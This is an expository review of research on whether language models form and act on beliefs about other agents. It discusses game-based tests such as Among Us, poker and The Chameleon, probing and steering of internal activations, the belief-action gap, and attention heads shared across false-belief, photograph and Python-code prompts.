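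The reasons players win or lose are much easier to find in small games. In the word-matching game that Rocca and colleagues tested, they set what each player knows, and each player makes only one choice. When a pair fails, the researchers can therefore check whether a player misjudged what its partner knew. A game of Werewolf involves dozens of choices but produces only one result. Reliably distinguishing an agent that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50% takes roughly 1,600 games with each.

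Researchers can combine the two approaches. They could stop a long game of Among Us at the start of a meeting and make two copies. In one, Ana saw the impostor leave the reactor room, and in the other she was looking the wrong way. The impostor knows whether Ana saw it, and everything else is the same. An impostor that understands Ana's position should admit being there in the first copy and may safely deny it in the second. Researchers could run each copy many times and ask the crewmates whom they suspect before and after the impostor speaks. This would show whether the impostor adapts its story to Ana's belief and whether the story makes the crewmates less suspicious of it.

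## Do models act on what they believe about others?

A game score does not separate a model's ability to form a belief about what another player knows from its ability to state that belief or act on it. For example, Ana sees the impostor, played by a model, leave the reactor room, and the impostor tells her it was never there. The model may have failed to work out what Ana knows. It may have worked this out but been unable to say so when asked. Or it may have been able to do both and still picked the wrong story.

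Comparing answers with actions, as EnactToM does with its literal and functional scores, helps separate the last two. The comparison doesn't show whether a wrong answer comes from a wrong belief, and some stated suspicions in Among Us are poorly calibrated, which is a reason not to take answers at face value. Some researchers therefore look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between reading a prompt and replying.

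### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one variable from internal activations. Researchers run a model on many games in which they know the hidden answer, such as an opponent's card, and record the activations $h$ just before the model chooses an action. They then fit weights $W$ and $b$ so that

$$f(h)=Wh+b$$

predicts the answer, and test the probe on games it has not seen. The language model itself doesn't change.

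A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Steering tests this by adding a direction $v$ to the activations, with a strength $\alpha$, while the model is running:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

If a probe associates the direction $v$ with a strong card, and the model folds more often after the change, then $v$ affects the model's choice.

### What probes found in three games

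Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied both methods to three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, and Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B from 2025. The prompts asked for an action and nothing else, so the models could not reason in writing. They played three games:

- **Repeated matrix games.** Two players each choose A or B, and a table shows the points for every combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from past rounds.
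- **An enlarged Kuhn poker.** Three players each receive a card numbered from 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card still in play wins the pot.
- **The Chameleon.** Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which one is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote goes wrong, or if it can name the secret word after the others catch it.

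The researchers compared what a probe could read ("internal beliefs") with what the model said when they asked it directly.

| Game | Hidden variable | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | The opponent's chance of playing A | Probe |
| Matrix games | The equilibrium strategies | Probe |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | The model's own statement |

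The exception probably comes from the method. An ordinary linear probe did not suit the secret words, so Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the activations matched the model's own embedding of each candidate word. Unlike a linear probe, this measure was not trained to be accurate.

The other probes' training also makes the comparison less even than it looks. The poker probe learned from about 1,300 hands how these particular opponents bet with each card, while the model had to answer from a single hand. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from knowledge the model never had.

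To check this with Llama in the matrix games, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the facts stated in the prompt instead of on the activations. It estimated the opponent's chance of playing A almost as well as the probe did, but that takes little more than counting. It was near chance at finding the equilibrium, so for that task the activations did contain something the network had computed. The same control in poker would show how much the probe had learned from the betting alone.

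These beliefs also differ in how closely they relate to theory of mind. Estimating an opponent's habit of playing A 63% of the time is no more theory of mind than counting moves in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent's card and the chameleon's identity come closer because they concern what another player knows, but none of the five variables is another player's false belief.

### More steps, less accuracy

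Sobotka and colleagues then told the models that the opponent was one of two types and varied how many steps it took to tell which:

1. Each type plays A with a stated probability, so the model has to estimate the opponent's rate and find the closer match.
2. Each type has one probability for red rounds and another for blue rounds, so the model has to make two estimates and match the pair.
3. The types differ only in their payoffs, so the model has to work out how each type would play in equilibrium before it can compare.

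With the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the first condition. Accuracy fell below 65% in the second, and in the third it levelled off or fell further, sometimes almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, which makes it less likely that the information was present in a form too complicated for a linear probe to detect.

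Part of the decline may come from weaker evidence about which type is playing. In the sample prompt for the first condition, the types play A 28% and 63% of the time. With eight past rounds, even a perfect reasoner would name the right type only about 85% of the time. In the sample for the third condition, the equilibrium rates are 51% and 70%, which lowers the perfect reasoner's accuracy to about 72%. But weaker evidence can't explain the fall between the first two conditions if the samples are typical, because the red rounds in the second sample nearly always reveal the type. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions differ in more than the number of steps.

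The models' internal beliefs also followed Bayes' rule less closely as games went on. If one type of player chooses A 28% of the time and a second type chooses it 63% of the time, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first, but too little later. The correlation between the models' changes in internal belief and the changes that Bayes' rule requires fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games.

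### Choosing the best response

A belief is useful to a player only if it leads to a better action. Suppose a model earns these points in a matrix game, taken from one of the sample prompts:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the model believes the opponent plays A 28% of the time, its best response is A, which is worth 0.28 × 3.7 + 0.72 × 9.1 = 7.6 points on average, compared with 5.4 for B.

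Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the beliefs that the probes decoded, and found that it earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure includes any gain, however small, so even a model that put 99% of its probability on the right action would fall short. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

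The models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated. A model could report what its opponent tended to do and then choose the worse action. This finding is important because it doesn't depend on a probe.

Still, many of these failures had nothing to do with the opponent. In another sample game, A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns it 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With random payoffs, half of all games have one action that is better against both of the opponent's moves. Those games aren't belief-critical, and a model that loses points in them has failed to compare numbers. Scoring them separately from the other games would show how much of the loss comes from ignoring the opponent.

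A preference for the letter A explains some of the mismatch between the models' beliefs and their actions. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. They still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt partly corrected this preference and changed the models' actions a great deal, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs across the games.

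In another result, the models seemed to succeed without a belief about the opponent. In a version of the two-type experiment that always stated the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86% in the third condition, where the opponent's type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the history and the payoffs. A simpler explanation may be that the "best response" was hardly better than the other action. An opponent that mixes A and B in equilibrium does so in proportions that give the other player the same expected payoff from either action, about 6.4 points in the game above. The design implies that the opponents in this condition played that way.

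Newer models are better at acting on what they believe about others. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed little gap between belief and action in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

### Why a steered model may not respond

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded beliefs influenced the models' choices by steering activations along the directions the probes had learned. They then checked whether a model's choices moved closer to those it made when the hidden fact really was different. In the matrix games, this happened in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about 50%. Steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also did no better than chance, but this test used the same untrained substitute that had decoded the words poorly.

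The researchers conclude that internal beliefs only weakly influence actions. But steering's 70% average success rate may understate the influence, because in half of the random matrix games a sensible player would choose the same action whatever it believed. If steering worked 90% of the time in the games where the belief matters and 50% of the time, the chance rate, in the rest, the average would be 70%.

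A direction in the model's activations that is good for reading a belief may be poor for changing it. The network may store the same information in several places, or combine it with other information before acting, so changing one copy has little effect.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would be one way for the failure to happen. The accurate estimate is present when the model chooses, in a form that the next part of the network could read in a single step, yet the model plays worse than the estimate would allow. That is a fair defence of their claim about lost payoffs, but weaker support for calling the estimate the model's belief, since their definition lets a belief be information that the model never uses. They acknowledge that they don't use the word "belief" as philosophers and psychologists do.

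A model can also fail to act on information it has when no other agent is involved. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. An agent that ignores a teammate's false belief may therefore have a general problem with acting on what it knows.

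Steering had little effect in the maze. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Changing the written reasoning by adding a sentence that called the model's second choice correct worked far better. The model switched every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 95% or more. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed steering doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

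They also found that the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after it had reasoned in writing, although the probes were then less accurate at decoding its position. The measure depends on estimates of how much the model valued each position. These estimates predicted its moves only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the three games above, in which the models had to act without writing anything first.

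### What traders say they believe

*TradeCraft*, an anonymous paper formatted as a 2026 conference submission, compares players' beliefs with their actions by asking for both during play. Two players each have a secret target item and try to make theirs first, using recipes from the video game Minecraft. Each can see what the other owns but not what the other is trying to make. They take turns proposing trades, which the other player accepts or rejects.

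Before each proposal or decision, the model rates every item from 0 to 10 in up to three ways:

- **Zero-order:** how useful the item is for its own target.
- **First-order:** how useful it thinks the item is to the other player.
- **Second-order:** how useful it thinks the other player believes the item is to the model.

The first-order ratings matter because a trade can help an opponent win. Suppose a model can trade wood for iron. It rates wood 2 and iron 8 for itself, so the trade looks good. But if it thinks wood is worth 9 to the other player and iron only 1, it may lose the game by accepting.

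The study tested GPT-4o (2024) and o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 (all 2025), each against a copy of itself. GPT-5's first-order ratings were closest to its opponent's ratings, and GPT-4o's were furthest away. These ratings became more accurate as games went on. The study could not check the second-order ratings because the opponents rated items only for their own use.

To see whether the ratings were related to decisions, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts whether a player accepts a trade:

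$$U=(G_0-\rho L_0)+w_1(G_1-\gamma L_1)+w_2(G_2-\kappa L_2).$$

$G$ is the total rating of the items the player would get, $L$ is the total rating of the items it would give away, and the subscript is the order of the rating. In the iron trade, with $\rho$, $\gamma$ and $w_1$ all equal to 1 and no second-order ratings, $U$ is (8 − 2) + (1 − 9) = −2, which counts against accepting. The table shows how well the formula predicted decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

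| Model | Asked for zero-order only | Asked for first-order too | Asked for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The results are only tentative evidence that the models' decisions depend on their beliefs about the other player, because the columns come from different sets of games and the formula gains adjustable weights from left to right. There were also only 20 tasks, each played once per setting, and scores varied a lot between subsets of tasks. A fairer test would use only the games in which the model gave all three ratings, and predict the same decisions with and without the higher-order ratings.

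Asking for ratings also changed how the models played. As the researchers asked for higher-order ratings, GPT-4o and o3 offered less in return for what they requested, while o4-mini and GPT-5 made more balanced offers. The study did not relate either change to winning, and a generous offer can be a mistake in a race.

The paper concludes that "having" theory of mind and "using" it are separable. GPT-4o is an unexpected example, since its beliefs about the other player were the least accurate, yet the formula predicted its decisions perfectly. A model can evidently act in line with its stated beliefs and still play badly because those beliefs are wrong. When GPT-4o gave all three ratings, the fitted weights suggested that appearing to gain influenced its decisions more than actually gaining did.

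### Beliefs, photographs and Python

These studies all test whether a belief influences an answer or an action. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked how a model produces the right answer to a Sally-Anne question. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B and repeated part of the work on Gemma-2-27B, both released in 2024.

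The study uses three kinds of prompt with the same structure. In each, something represents the world, the world changes, and the representation either becomes outdated or does not.

| Kind | Outdated | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it afterwards |
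| Python code | `b` is a copy of the list `a`, which then changes | `b` is another name for `a`, so it changes too |

The photographs follow Zaitchik's control for the original Sally-Anne test. The code goes further, because it has no story, no people and no scene.

The researchers then tested which attention heads affected the model's choice of answer. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920 of them. For each head, they saved its output on one prompt, inserted it while the model read a matched prompt, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. Some pairs of prompts differed only in whether the representation was outdated or up to date, and others only in which answer was right.

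One group of heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the representation differed from the world, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence. A largely separate group, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When divergence and the answer changed at once, adding the two sets of effects predicted the result almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98).

The divergence heads were much the same for all three kinds of prompt. Their effects correlated at 0.90 between belief and code prompts, 0.85 between photograph and code prompts, and 0.76 between belief and photograph prompts. If the mechanism were specific to minds or tied to familiar stories, the model should not have used it for Python code.

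Steering experiments support this conclusion. Using 22 divergence heads, the researchers found the direction that separates outdated from up-to-date prompts of each kind. On belief stories, the direction from photographs shifted the model's preference 111% as much as the belief stories' own direction did, and the direction from code shifted it 75% as much. Directions transferred less well in other cases, such as on photograph prompts, where the direction from code had only 23% of the effect of the photographs' own direction.

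Steering worked much better here than in the strategic games, perhaps because Sahin and colleagues first found heads that affected the answer, whereas Sobotka and colleagues used directions that were good for reading a variable. The models and tasks also differ, and a shift in preference is easier to produce than a changed answer. In another experiment, removing a divergence signal from false-belief stories made the retrieval heads attend mostly to the truck's current location, but the model's accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%.

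### Does theory of mind need its own mechanism?

One view is that success on a false-belief task counts as theory of mind only if the system has a way of representing minds in particular. Brain-imaging studies give this view some support. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about false photographs. Researchers usually infer from this that people have machinery dedicated to thinking about minds, though some question the comparison. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in Qwen. On this view, Qwen treated the false belief like any other outdated information, so its success does not count as theory of mind.

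The other view is that theory of mind requires only the right behaviour across enough conditions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. Riemer and colleagues' functional theory of mind is broadly similar. The standard is still demanding. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and others in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories chosen to be difficult, where characters come and go, talk and move things.

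Theory of mind does not seem to require a dedicated mechanism. People use the same memory and language to think about photographs and beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that people lack theory of mind. A dedicated mechanism would not be enough either, because a network could have attention heads that respond only to Sally-Anne stories and are useless for anything else.

The shared heads also perform only part of the computation. To register that Alice's belief is outdated, the model must first infer that someone who has driven away can't see the truck move. With a photograph, it must infer which event came first, and with code, what copying does. Sahin and colleagues measured the heads' output at the end of the prompt, after most of these inferences were complete. The step that requires some understanding of what people can see may or may not have its own mechanism, and they leave open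 the possibility that the models have other circuits specific to beliefs.

Mechanisms matter for predicting what a model will do in untested situations. The question in each of these belief stories is about one person, whose belief is either current or out of date, so a single signal meaning "use the old value" is enough. If Alice thought the truck was on Elm Avenue, Carla had heard a false rumour that it was on Oak Street, and it was really on Juniper Lane, the model would also need to keep track of who believed what. Sahin and colleagues propose extending the work to stories with more possible answers and more than one person's belief.

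A game could give a model a reason to act on what it believes about others. Suppose Alice and Carla are both about to drive to the truck, and the agent can pay to have one road closed. Anyone who tries to take that road has to go back and ask for directions. The agent should close Elm Avenue if only Alice is in a hurry and Oak Street if only Carla is. If a model chose correctly, and swapping the signals for the two women's beliefs made it close the other road, it would be using beliefs that it attributed to particular people. The fact that the same attention heads also help it read Python would be a weak reason to deny that this was theory of mind.
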